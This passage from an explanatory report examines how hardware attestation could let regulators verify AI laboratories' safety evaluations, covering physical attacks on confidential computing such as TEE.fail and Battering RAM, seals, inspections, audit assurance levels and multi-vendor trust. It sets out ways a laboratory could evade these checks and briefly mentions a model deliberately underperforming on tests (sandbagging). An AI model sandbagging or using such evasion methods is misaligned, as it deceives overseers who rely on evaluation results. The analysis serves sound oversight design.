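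Encrypting a server's memory is not enough to protect it from whoever holds the server, contrary to what had been assumed. The researchers say no simple software patch can fix this, so the update process vendors use for firmware flaws doesn't help, because there is no corrected version for a verifier to require. The regulator must either get different hardware or protect the existing hardware with external safeguards.

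DDRop requires the attacker to control the server's software as well as have physical access to the machine. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider, who would need two separate break-ins, but the server's owner has both kinds of access from the day of delivery. The team has published the design of its device and the code, so a laboratory would not have to repeat the research.

The more limited result on AMD's processors is a weak reason to prefer them, because TEE.fail worked on AMD's recent products. All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. No AI developer is publicly known to have used one to deceive a regulator, and hardly any regulator yet relies on attestations that would be worth forging.

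The findings weaken the evidence that a valid attestation provides. In the earlier example, a regulator with a 10 per cent suspicion of cheating learned nothing from a valid attestation if a cheating laboratory could always forge one. A capable laboratory left alone with one of these servers is now close to being able to do that. If physical safeguards cut its chance of forging an attestation undetected to 10 per cent, a valid attestation would lower the regulator's suspicion to about 1.1 per cent, and almost all of that improvement would come from the safeguards.

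### What the vendors offer for newer hardware

Intel recommends a stronger mode of memory encryption that checks data integrity and is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The company says this mode can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's announcement on TEE.fail lists both generations among the affected products, so the mode is at best a partial remedy.

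AMD has occasionally fixed flaws that its threat model didn't require it to fix, including the secure-processor flaw mentioned earlier, which it fixed in December 2025, but it did not do so for TEE.fail. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of its new Vera Rubin processors at close to normal speed. That should make protected computing more practical for large models, but the claim is about scale and performance, not resistance to physical attack.

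None of these statements commits a vendor to a product that resists attacks by its owner. The first version of SGX suggests that at least one of the missing checks is technically possible, though with drawbacks. Vendors have little commercial reason to accept those drawbacks while their largest customers are cloud companies that guard their own buildings. A government that wanted such a product would probably have to require it through purchasing contracts or regulation, then wait for a new generation of chips.

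### Evidence, resistance and response

People use "tamper-proof" loosely for three kinds of device. Tamper-evident devices show that someone has opened them, like a medicine bottle with foil under the cap. Tamper-resistant devices are hard to break into, like a safe. Tamper-responding devices detect an attempt and act on it, like a cash box that stains the banknotes when a thief forces it open. In computing, the usual response is to erase the secret keys.

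FIPS 140-3, a 2019 US government standard for equipment that holds cryptographic keys, combines these properties in four levels. The table simplifies its physical requirements.

| Level | What the standard requires | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None against deliberate tampering |
| 2 | An opaque casing, with seals, coatings or locks that show interference | Tamper-evident |
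| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase secrets if somebody opens a cover or door | Tamper-resistant, with some response |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that erase secrets if somebody penetrates it from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Fully tamper-responding |

A certificate at one of these levels applies only inside a boundary the manufacturer defines, which might enclose a single security chip and leave out the server's memory. Since none of the four findings required anyone to open a processor, even a Level 4 security chip inside the processor would not necessarily have prevented them. The protected boundary would have to enclose the whole server.

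The standard is also written for owners who want their devices to be secure. The documentation for a Level 2 device typically specifies how often the operator should examine the seals. That works for a bank protecting its own keys, but in the safety-evaluation case it would make the laboratory responsible for detecting its own tampering.

IBM's cryptographic cards for mainframes have met Level 4, the highest level of the standard's previous version, and their sensors run on batteries so that the protection continues during shipping. But these cards are small and produce little heat, whereas a server with eight H100 processors can draw about 10 kilowatts, all of which has to leave the enclosure as heat. Cooling pipes, power cables and network connections all need openings in the enclosure. Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research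 challenge.

A false alarm is also harder to recover from in an AI server. If a sensor on a mainframe card mistakes a bump for a break-in, the owner can restore the keys from a backup onto a new card, but a device key that exists only in one chip's fuses has no backup. The guarantee processor described in section 4 would erase its secrets on intrusion and could also blow fuses, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the processor's designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

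### What a seal needs around it

Tamper evidence is cheaper and could be added to existing servers, but a seal alone offers little protection. Roger Johnston's team, at Los Alamos and later Argonne National Laboratory, examined more than 200 kinds of seal and found ways to defeat all of them, usually within minutes and with simple tools. Whether anyone would notice the tampering depends on the procedures for using and checking the seal.

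The inspectors first need a record of the original state of both the seal and the machine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long used a metal seal with random scratches on the inside. The agency photographs the scratches before it issues the seal and compares them when the seal comes back, so a copy with the right serial number would fail. Apple's photographs of the components inside each server, taken before workers close the case, are a good model for the machine's record.

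A seal can only preserve a machine's state at the time of sealing. KU Leuven says that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace", so an inspector who opens a server that has been in the laboratory for a year cannot rule out an earlier attack. If the laboratory has already copied a key, sealing the server does not stop it from using that key. This is a large problem for existing data centres, whose servers would need new keys or replacement. The regulator could trust seals on new machines that inspectors closed before delivery.

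Independent inspectors then have to check the seals often enough to have a good chance of detecting tampering. A cluster with 100,000 AI chips has about 12,500 servers. If inspectors check 500 random servers a month, their chance of picking one particular server is 4 per cent each month and about 39 per cent over a year. Checking seals destroys nothing, unlike delayering chips, so inspectors could check far more servers if they had the staff. For safety evaluations, they could designate 20 servers and check every one before and after each test.

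Custody is probably the most laborious part, because AI servers break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 processors, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 37 hardware problems a day. Many of these would require a technician to open a server, which breaks its seal. An inspector would have to attend the repair, or the laboratory would have to send the server to a supervised workshop and receive a sealed replacement. Spare memory modules and circuit boards would need custody as well.

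Finally, a broken seal must have a consequence. If 1 per cent of seals broke by accident each year, the cluster above would have 125 such breaks annually, and a regulator that opened a fraud investigation each time would soon stop doing so. Under a better rule, the regulator would automatically remove any server with a broken seal from the list of accepted machines, whatever the reason, and disregard its attestations since the last successful check. It could then reserve investigations for suspicious patterns, such as seals that tend to break just before an evaluation.

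### Three kinds of adversary

How much of this is necessary depends on who might cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides adversaries into three tiers.

The first group consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. According to the paper, they would probably attack mainly through software, for example by changing weakly protected firmware or disguising one kind of workload as another. Existing techniques such as signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can, in principle, counter these attacks.

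The second tier consists of well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. They could realistically mount physical attacks on selected chips, using tools already on the market. According to the paper, the proposed metering circuits, at about 40,000 transistors, probably lack room for proper defences against such attacks. A single hardened enclosure is easier to defend, but a successful attack on it would compromise everything inside.

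The third tier consists of states, which have laboratories that can open a chip, edit its circuits or reconstruct its design. According to the paper, such work does not scale, because even a very capable state could hardly edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time.

The paper therefore sets a standard short of perfect protection. For the first two tiers, cheating should cost more than compliance. For states, the standard is only the tamper evidence mentioned earlier, which could come from inspections, examination of the chips or inconsistencies in a registry. The model is the IAEA, which cannot stop a state from diverting nuclear material but aims to ensure that the diversion is detected.

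The recent findings make the first tier harder to distinguish from the second. A physical attack that costs under $200 and follows a published design is within the means of any company that can afford an AI server. The deterrent is the risk of getting caught, since several employees would have to know about the attack and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate verification layers, partly because neither depends on chips.

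This also changes the sum behind "more expensive than compliance". If a false evaluation result is worth G to the laboratory, the attack costs c, and the laboratory expects to lose L if it is caught, then cheating pays whenever

G > c + pL

where p is the chance of discovery. With a c of $200, the cost of the attack hardly matters. If releasing a model on time is worth $50 million and discovery would cost $500 million, the regulator needs p to be above 10 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why inspections and penalties now have to do most of the work that tamper resistance was supposed to do. A state that considers the model vital to its security might not be deterred at any realistic value of L.

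### One stolen key, many false statements

The claim that physical attacks do not scale is convincing for some uses of hardware but much less so for attestation. If every chip contains a meter that limits its computation, a laboratory that wants to exceed the limit on 100,000 chips has to defeat all or most of the meters. To forge a safety evaluation, however, it may need only one key. Before an inspector arrives, the laboratory can copy that key in an afternoon and use it to sign any number of statements on any computer.

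The comparison with nuclear safeguards is also weaker here. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of less sensitive material such as low-enriched uranium within a year. These periods roughly reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, so an inspection weeks after the diversion can still be in time. A stolen key, however, is useful within minutes. Inspectors can also detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains in the store, whereas copying a key leaves the original in the chip, working as before.

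Unannounced visits alone do not prevent a laboratory from forging an evaluation on hardware it holds. If inspectors come at random, on average once every 30 days, a laboratory that needs three days to forge an evaluation has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing before they arrive. Inspectors may still find the broken seal afterwards, unless the laboratory has replaced it convincingly, but by then the regulator may have approved the model and the laboratory may have released it.

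A fairly simple remedy for that last problem is to treat an attestation as provisional until the next successful inspection. The regulator would receive the evaluation result, send inspectors to the server that produced it, and approve the model only if the seals were intact. This adds the delay that plutonium provides naturally. Each release would be held up by a few days, which seems tolerable for a major model. But with continuous reporting, such as a running count of computation, a broken seal discovered months later could invalidate a long stretch of records that would be hard to reconstruct.

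Registries, cameras and sealed enclosures can narrow the window further, though each covers a different part of it.

A registry lists the keys of declared machines, and the verifier rejects all others. Without one, the seals on the laboratory's servers would be almost pointless, because the laboratory could buy another server through an intermediary, extract its key at leisure and use that key instead. In a related recommendation, Intel says that platform owners can identify the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. This reassures a cloud customer because it ties the machine to a company with guarded premises. A regulator learns only that the laboratory has physical access to the machine, so it needs both the registry and the seals. The registry does not stop a laboratory from using a declared machine's key elsewhere, although records of an impossible workload might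 expose this.

Cameras shorten the time between an attack and its discovery. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the TEE.fail attack as taking three minutes, so a camera that photographed each rack every minute should catch somebody opening a server. The camera would need a tamper-evident housing and a way to sign its images, and an independent reviewer would have to check them. A laboratory might reasonably worry about what else the camera recorded. Pointing it at the outside of closed racks would reduce that worry, and detecting an opened server doesn't require a view inside it.

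If a sealed enclosure only shows signs of interference, forged attestations can go undetected until the next inspection. An enclosure that erased the key before an intruder could extract it would prevent this, so research into the unsolved problems of cooling and false alarms is worth funding. Until those problems are solved, regulators must either inspect frequently or accept that some forgeries will be discovered late.

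For a small set of evaluation servers, the available measures could fit together like this:

1. Inspectors watch the servers' final assembly, photograph the components, record the public keys and apply the seals.
2. The servers travel under seal to the laboratory, and the verifier accepts evaluation results only from the recorded keys.
3. Cameras watch the racks, and the laboratory announces every repair in advance.
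4. After an evaluation, inspectors check the seals and the images before the regulator relies on the result.
5. If anything is wrong, the laboratory repeats the evaluation on another server, and the first one leaves the list.

A laboratory could still cheat under this scheme by counterfeiting a seal, bribing an inspector, or exploiting a flaw that requires no physical access. But it would need several people and several successes in a row, whereas now it might need only one technician with a $200 device. For a commercial laboratory under a domestic regulator, that added difficulty probably makes cheating not worth the risk.

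A rival state could do all of these things at once, and its own police would control access to the building. Baker and colleagues expect verification that relies on chips or attached devices to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. They also propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, so that the inspected party would not have sole control of the hardware. These clusters could run a full evaluation, which needs relatively few chips, but they would be too small for a training run on 100,000 chips. Most of those chips would stay in buildings that the state controls.

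## From a valid attestation to a conclusion about compliance

Suppose the device key has never left the chip, nobody has tampered with the server, and the vendor has behaved honestly. A valid attestation then shows the regulator that E ran on M and produced R. To conclude that the laboratory is keeping the rules, the regulator also needs other facts, most of which a chip cannot measure.

### The conditional form of the claim

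Write V for "the attestation is valid", A₁ to Aₙ for the assumptions behind it (the seven conditions in the first section are one such list), and C for "a genuine chip ran software with these hashes on inputs with these hashes". Attestation supports the statement

if V and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then C

A valid attestation is not enough to conclude that the laboratory complies. The regulator also needs premises that the vendor cannot endorse, because they are not about its chips. For example, E must be able to find the danger in question, and the laboratory must not have done forbidden work on another machine.

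The regulator can put a rough number on the assumptions without knowing how they depend on one another. If assumption i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, so

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

If five assumptions each have a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all five hold is at least 90 per cent. It is 90.4 per cent if the failures are independent and 98 per cent if they always occur together. The lower bound is safer to use because several assumptions usually depend on the same vendor, and nobody knows how closely their failures are linked. Nobody has good data for the 2 per cent either. Even if the 90 per cent were well founded, it would be a probability for C only and would not account for the premises about compliance.

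### Approved code can still be wrong

If the approved software has a bug, every machine with the approved hash has the same bug.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues shows how much code has to work correctly. It runs the laboratory's model and the auditor's test in a sandbox, a restricted area within the protected environment, so that neither can interfere with the measurements. The sandbox itself therefore has to work too. Anyone can rebuild and inspect the base software, but the auditor shares its test code and questions only with the regulator, so the public has to trust the regulator about that part.

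According to the text of their paper, the signature at the end of an audit covers the result, the model and the test, but the line of pseudocode that requests the signature lists only the hashes of the model and the test. The mistake is probably in the listing and not in the prototype. But if software followed the listing literally, its hash would still match the reference value, but the signature would not cover the result, so a laboratory could change the score without affecting the attestation.

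Other choices in the code change the result without being errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the prototype's model scored 51.4 per cent, or 57.4 per cent if the scoring leaves out answers that the software could not read. The software also skipped any prompt that was too long for the model's settings. A hash stops the laboratory from changing such choices afterwards, but somebody still has to decide beforehand whether they are sensible.

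### Which model the machine measured

An attestation covers a model only if somebody has arranged for the machine to hash it. Sokolov's experiment is useful for seeing how this works. It uses the design of a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in many computers, which keeps measurements in registers. Software cannot simply write a value into one of these registers. It can only submit a new measurement m, which the chip combines with the old value:

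new value = H(old value ‖ m)

A register's final value depends on every measurement and their order, so later software cannot erase an earlier entry. But if nobody submits the model's hash, the registers hold the same values whichever model the machine runs. A laboratory whose machine measures only its start-up software could replace M with a better-behaved model and still produce a valid attestation.

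Sokolov gave the model its own register and had the security chip sign the registers together with the hash of a record of what an AI agent had done. His verifier gives separate verdicts on the record and the machine. The first is that somebody authorised the action, that nobody did, or that the record doesn't settle the question. The second is that the machine matches its reference values, that it doesn't, or that the evidence it sent is too old. He is most interested in the case where the action looks properly authorised in the record but the machine was not in the state the operator claimed.

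Sokolov's tests, described in the first section, gave the right verdict each time, but they covered only three of the nine combinations because he used one invented record that was authorised throughout. He simulated the security chip in software, so the experiment supports the protocol but provides no evidence about hardware. He says the next step is a study with a real security chip, a full verifier and a model that the machine has actually measured.

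It would be good for a regulator to give two separate verdicts, as he does, one on whether the machine is genuine and one on whether someone authorised the action. Proof of either is no evidence of the other.

Even when the machine measures a model, that model may differ from the one the laboratory releases. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into memory. In a preparation step, their protected environment compresses the full model, hashes both versions and signs a statement that the compressed version came from the full one. The laboratory may then release the full model based on an audit of the compressed one.

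That signed statement is good evidence of where the compressed model came from, but much weaker evidence that the two models behave alike. On a summarising task, the compressed model's summaries had an average similarity to the reference summaries of about 0.47, against 0.58 for the uncompressed model. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, while the paper gives both 54.6 and 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model. The uncompressed model also had different settings, so compression may not explain the whole difference. A regulator checking for dangerous abilities should worry about this gap, because an audit of the compressed model would understate what the released model can do.

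Schnabl and colleagues expect models that fit on one graphics processor to need no compression if the processor has built-in protection. Larger models would still need a preparation step.

### What the evaluation can find

An attestation can be valid even if the test it covers is a bad one. Baker and colleagues make the same point about agreements between states. Even if an inspecting party confirmed beyond doubt that a model scored below some limit on a risk evaluation, it would need a separate analysis to show that staying below the limit addresses the risk. Baker and colleagues leave the design of good technical rules to other work.

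A single test result may cover only a small part of a model's behaviour, as the safety test in the Attestable Audits prototype shows. The team gave the model 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, and a second program classed 12 of the responses (2.4 per cent) as toxic. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.4 and 4.1 per cent. Only 1.78 per cent of ToxicChat consists of jailbreak attempts, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, so a typical sample of 500 would contain about nine. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone determined to misuse it. However, Schnabl and colleagues chose their tests to show that the system works, not to certify a model.

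Because the environment releases only an aggregate result, the regulator also cannot read the answers and notice, for example, that all the failures concerned one subject. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and the hashes would still match because the right model did take the right test.

Suppose that 20 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that the evaluation catches half of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Among models that pass, the share that are dangerous is

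(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11 per cent

This example assumes that no laboratory cheats and that the attestation is perfect, so better hardware would leave the figure at 11 per cent. A test that caught 90 per cent of dangerous models would lower it to about 2.4 per cent.

### Machines and results that nobody reported

Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks. The inspecting party has to confirm that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in hidden data centres or in spare capacity at known ones. Attestation of declared workloads contributes directly to the first task. It contributes to the second only if the inspecting party can also show that the declared work accounts for all the available chips, because an undeclared machine sends no attestation.

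The size of this gap depends on the rule. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This assumes that each chip averages 40 per cent of its peak speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training. A regulator has some chance of finding a cluster that size through its power use, the chip sales behind it or the people who work there. But a laboratory might need only one server for a few days to remove the safeguards from a model it has already trained, and even perfect attestations from 100,000 declared chips would give the regulator no evidence about that server.

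An attestation shows that a record is genuine, but not that the laboratory has handed over all its records. In the Attestable Audits experiment, the same compressed model produced toxic responses in 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent of cases on three set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. If a rule required a rate below 2 per cent, one of the three runs would pass, and a laboratory free to choose could submit only that run, with a valid attestation. More generally, if a model has a 20 per cent chance of passing an evaluation by luck, a laboratory that runs it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once.

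The regulator can't reliably expose this by running the test again. Sokolov explains that when a model samples its words at random, an outsider can't repeat a run and get the same output. For that, the machine would also have to measure the model's settings and the state of its random number generator. Even then, the repeat would have to follow the same numerical procedure, because chips that divide a sum among many circuits may round it differently.

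A better remedy is to control the number of attempts. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor sends in the encrypted test for each audit, so it can count the audits and require a result from every one. The laboratory could still practise on similar questions, but not on the real ones. It could also interrupt a run or block the result and blame a fault. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial of service (attacks that stop a system from working) from their threat model. A regulator could decide in advance to count an unfinished run as a failure unless the laboratory can explain it. Because AI servers break down often, the rule would need to allow for some honest faults, and a dishonest laboratory would try to use the full allowance.

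### Changes after the measurement

A measurement describes software at the moment the machine loaded it, so the recorded hash stays the same if somebody later exploits a bug to take over the running program. Schnabl and colleagues reduce this risk by starting each user session in a new environment with empty memory and no permanent storage, so nothing from an earlier session should carry over.

Their design also lets users check that the laboratory has not replaced the model since the audit. The protected environment shuts down if the hashes differ, and each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit result. A user who receives a harmful answer could take this statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. This is probably the most useful part of the design for governance, because it connects the audit to what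 people use.

The check becomes less practical the more often a laboratory updates its model, because any change, however harmless, changes the model's hash. Suppose a laboratory updates its model every two weeks and the regulator repeats the evaluation every 13 weeks. The tested version is in service about 15 per cent of the time. For the other 85 per cent, the regulator must either keep the new versions off the market or accept them on the assumption that they resemble the tested one. Much of a product's behaviour also depends on things outside the model, such as the filters that block certain requests, the standing instructions the model receives and the tools it can use. A laboratory could remove a filter without changing the model's hash.

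In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. Attestation could help, because a verifier that receives a new hash can withdraw the old approval at once, without waiting for anyone to read a report. But it would not detect a change in anything the machine does not measure.

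### A genuine attestation from another machine

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protection for internet connections, lets a client such as a browser or the regulator's computer check which server it has reached. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that this check provides no assurance about the server's software or hardware. Attestation can provide that assurance, but only if both checks are about the same machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that valid identity and valid evidence are insufficient "if they authenticate different endpoints".

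This turned out to be a real weakness in 2026. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports that in several designs, including some already in use, a client could accept a genuine attestation from one machine while its connection was exposed to another. The designs wrongly assumed that a valid attestation belongs to the machine at the other end of the connection. The affected vendors and the relevant internet standards groups have acknowledged the finding. One of the systems was Meta's, and the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed it extensively without finding the problem. Approved code could likewise contain flaws that careful reviewers missed.

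A regulator that looked up this finding only by its vulnerability number, CVE-2026-33697, might conclude that some of the systems reported as affected were safe. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* names Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems, and mentions the number beside them. But the number's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, is about a third product, Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors.

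It is not yet clear how complete the repair will be. SC Media reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection and that none prevented the problem. Sardar concludes that attestation during the opening exchange of a connection may not be enough on its own, and proposes doing it afterwards. He and others are still analysing that proposal. *Session Attestation* describes another design, TLSLatch, which attests the origin of the key for the current connection and holds back the server's outgoing data until the check succeeds. Its developers tested it on processors from the Chinese company Hygon.

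*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proposes proving that the attesting machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation on whose premises physical attacks are infeasible. Like Intel's advice on identifying a machine's owner, this would not help much when the owner is the laboratory under inspection, because the regulator needs to know which of the laboratory's machines it has reached.

Misdirecting the regulator's connection may do little damage to the evaluation itself if one signature from a genuine chip covers the hashes of M, E and R. But if the regulator sends the secret questions over an exposed connection, the laboratory could read them and train the model to answer them well. Every later evaluation with those questions would then produce a valid attestation of a worthless score. Users face a similar problem, because they might receive the audit evidence from the protected machine and their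 answers from another machine running a different model.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Because attestation leaves so much open, it is best seen as one tool within an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how far the auditor can rule out error and deception. The last column of the table gives their estimates from January 2026, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on significant investment beginning soon.

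| Level | What the auditor works from | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
| 2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
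| 3, high | Years of continuous access to all models and decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Compromised hardware supply chains and collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with hardware attestation | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

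They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

Their scheme includes hardware attestation only at level 4, alongside destructive testing of sample chips, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and several audit teams that share no dependencies. A laboratory therefore does not reach level 4 just by offering attested evaluation results. If the auditor relies on the laboratory's own statements for everything else, the audit may be no better than level 1, apart from the strong protection of those results.

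Attestation could still be useful lower on the scale. At level 2, auditors are supposed to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures, patterns in a model's outputs that help to identify it. Comparing attested hashes would be more exact where the hardware allows it. This seems a more realistic early use of attestation than treaty verification, because a level 2 audit already assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

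Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine the whole company as well as its models. An unreleased system can do harm if the company's staff use it, and safety depends partly on who can overrule a warning, which no chip measures.

### What a pass is worth

These gaps all affect how much the regulator should learn from a pass. Suppose that 10 per cent of laboratories cheat and that honest laboratories pass the whole check 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 laboratories under a strict check, which cheating laboratories pass 5 per cent of the time, and a lax one, which they pass 50 per cent of the time.

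| | Number | Pass the strict check | Pass the lax check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest laboratories | 900 | 891 | 891 |
| Cheating laboratories | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that a laboratory which passed is cheating | | 0.6% | 5.3% |

Failing either check is strong evidence of cheating. About 91 per cent of the laboratories that fail the strict check are cheating, as are about 85 per cent of those that fail the lax one. The regulator should still investigate before it punishes anyone, since each check also fails nine honest laboratories.

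The rate at which honest laboratories pass is fairly easy to estimate from experience. The rate at which cheating laboratories pass is harder to estimate because those that succeed don't report it. That rate also depends on the easiest way to cheat rather than the average one. The earlier calculation with five assumptions treated failures as accidents, but a dishonest laboratory looks for them.

Suppose a laboratory has two independent ways to cheat. Forging an attestation works 1 per cent of the time, and using an undeclared machine works 50 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of them works is 50.5 per cent, and there is a 5.36 per cent chance that a laboratory that passes has cheated. If the vendor makes forgery ten times less likely to work, that second figure falls to 5.32 per cent. If the regulator instead learns to find undeclared machines nine times out of ten, it falls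 to about 1.2 per cent. Once the hardware is reasonably sound, a regulator should probably spend its next dollar on finding undeclared machines or improving the evaluation. Current servers are not yet that sound when the laboratory itself holds them.

### A thousand attestations from one vendor

A regulator can make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it if the errors are independent. Suppose each machine independently has a 5 per cent chance of a weakness that would let a cheating laboratory forge its attestation. The chance that the laboratory could forge the attestations of two given machines is then 0.25 per cent.

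Now add a 1 per cent chance that somebody has compromised the vendor's root key, which would make every attestation under it forgeable. If r is that chance and q is the chance of a weakness in any one machine, a laboratory can forge all n attestations with probability

r + (1 − r)qⁿ

| Attestations required | Chance that all are forgeable, with no risk to the root | With a 1 per cent risk to the root |
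|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

The second and third attestations are useful, but further ones add little because a compromised root would make all of them unreliable at once. However many the regulator collects, the chance that they are all false never falls below 1 per cent. Repetition also doesn't help the regulator discover a compromised root, because the thousandth false attestation would verify just as well as the first.

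The same arithmetic applies to a regulator with one attestation from each of 1,000 laboratories. If each attestation had an independent 1 per cent chance of being unreliable, the regulator should expect about ten unreliable ones and could be almost certain that most were sound. If the 1 per cent risk comes entirely from a root that all the attestations share, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none is unreliable and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are. A regulator can tolerate ten bad reports, particularly if it has other ways to find them, but if all 1,000 were unreliable it would have no attested evidence about any laboratory. Only evidence that does not depend on the same root can reduce that risk.

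## Ways to divide or reduce trust in one vendor

The most direct way to get evidence with a different root is to use a second vendor. Suppose the laboratory runs the same evaluation on two machines, one with vendor A's chips and one with vendor B's, and the regulator accepts the result only if both attestations are valid and agree. Someone who stole vendor A's root key could forge only one of the two attestations.

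### Two vendors for the same claim

Each attestation has to cover the whole claim. An ordinary AI server already produces two attestations, but they are not enough because they cover different parts of the machine. Only a second machine that repeats the entire evaluation removes the need to trust the first vendor.

How much this helps depends on how separate the vendors are. Suppose the laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of being able to forge each vendor's attestation, and let s be the chance of a common cause that makes both forgeable at once. If there is no common cause, the chance for each vendor is u = (0.05 − s)/(1 − s). As in the earlier calculation with a shared root key, the chance that the laboratory can forge both is

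s + (1 − s)u²

| Part of the 5 per cent that comes from a common cause | Chance that both attestations are forgeable |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| One fifth (s = 1%) | 1.2% |
| Half (s = 2.5%) | 2.6% |
| All (s = 5%) | 5% |

A second attestation makes forgery 20 times less likely if the vendors are fully separate, but only about four times less likely if they share a fifth of the risk.

AI chip vendors share many suppliers. TSMC makes accelerators for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, and O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies also dominate chipmaking equipment. A shared foundry compromises vendors' independence less than a shared key does, because a dishonest foundry would have to alter two different designs without either customer noticing. A regulator could probably ignore the shared foundry if it mainly fears mistakes at one vendor, but not if it represents a state that fears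 the government with power over the foundry.

Using two vendors protects less if their products share a security block, because a single design flaw would appear in both and the attacker would need no extra effort. Separate designs can also be vulnerable to the same attack. Intel and AMD developed their protections independently, but both excluded physical attacks from their threat models, and TEE.fail, a physical attack, affected both.

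If chips from two vendors must agree, either vendor can block a result, because one faulty or malicious chip can make an honest laboratory fail verification. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using three small processors from different manufacturers, which run the same instructions and vote. No single manufacturer could then forge or block a result. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two were compromised would be about 0.7 per cent, compared with a 0.25 per cent chance that both vendors were compromised in the two-vendor arrangement.

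The parts for a two-vendor evaluation exist, and Apple has made early use of the principle by requiring attestation from two independent vendors for some components. The laboratory would have to adapt its software to the second vendor's chips. Because those chips round arithmetic differently, the regulator would need to decide beforehand how far the two scores may differ. This seems affordable for an evaluation on 20 servers, but nobody is likely to train a large model twice to satisfy a regulator.

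### Open designs for the root of trust

OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the circuits that hold a chip's first secret and check its first firmware. Google launched OpenTitan in 2019, and it can be a separate security chip or a block inside a larger one. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra in 2022 as a block for data-centre processors. Its keys follow the DICE scheme.

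An open design lets anyone look for flaws or hidden functions, so a regulator no longer has to assume that the vendor has described its security circuits truthfully. An interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open designs, which are easier to study and whose developers are more willing to make changes. This is one anecdote, but it plausibly explains how openness leads to better security.

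The regulator must now assume that the factory made the published circuit and that the rest of the chip really uses it. Checking this takes the kind of imaging described earlier. Somebody still has to provision the device key. If AMD and NVIDIA both adopted Caliptra, a flaw in it would raise s in the formula above. Two open designs from different teams might be the best combination, though that would split the limited number of people able to review them.

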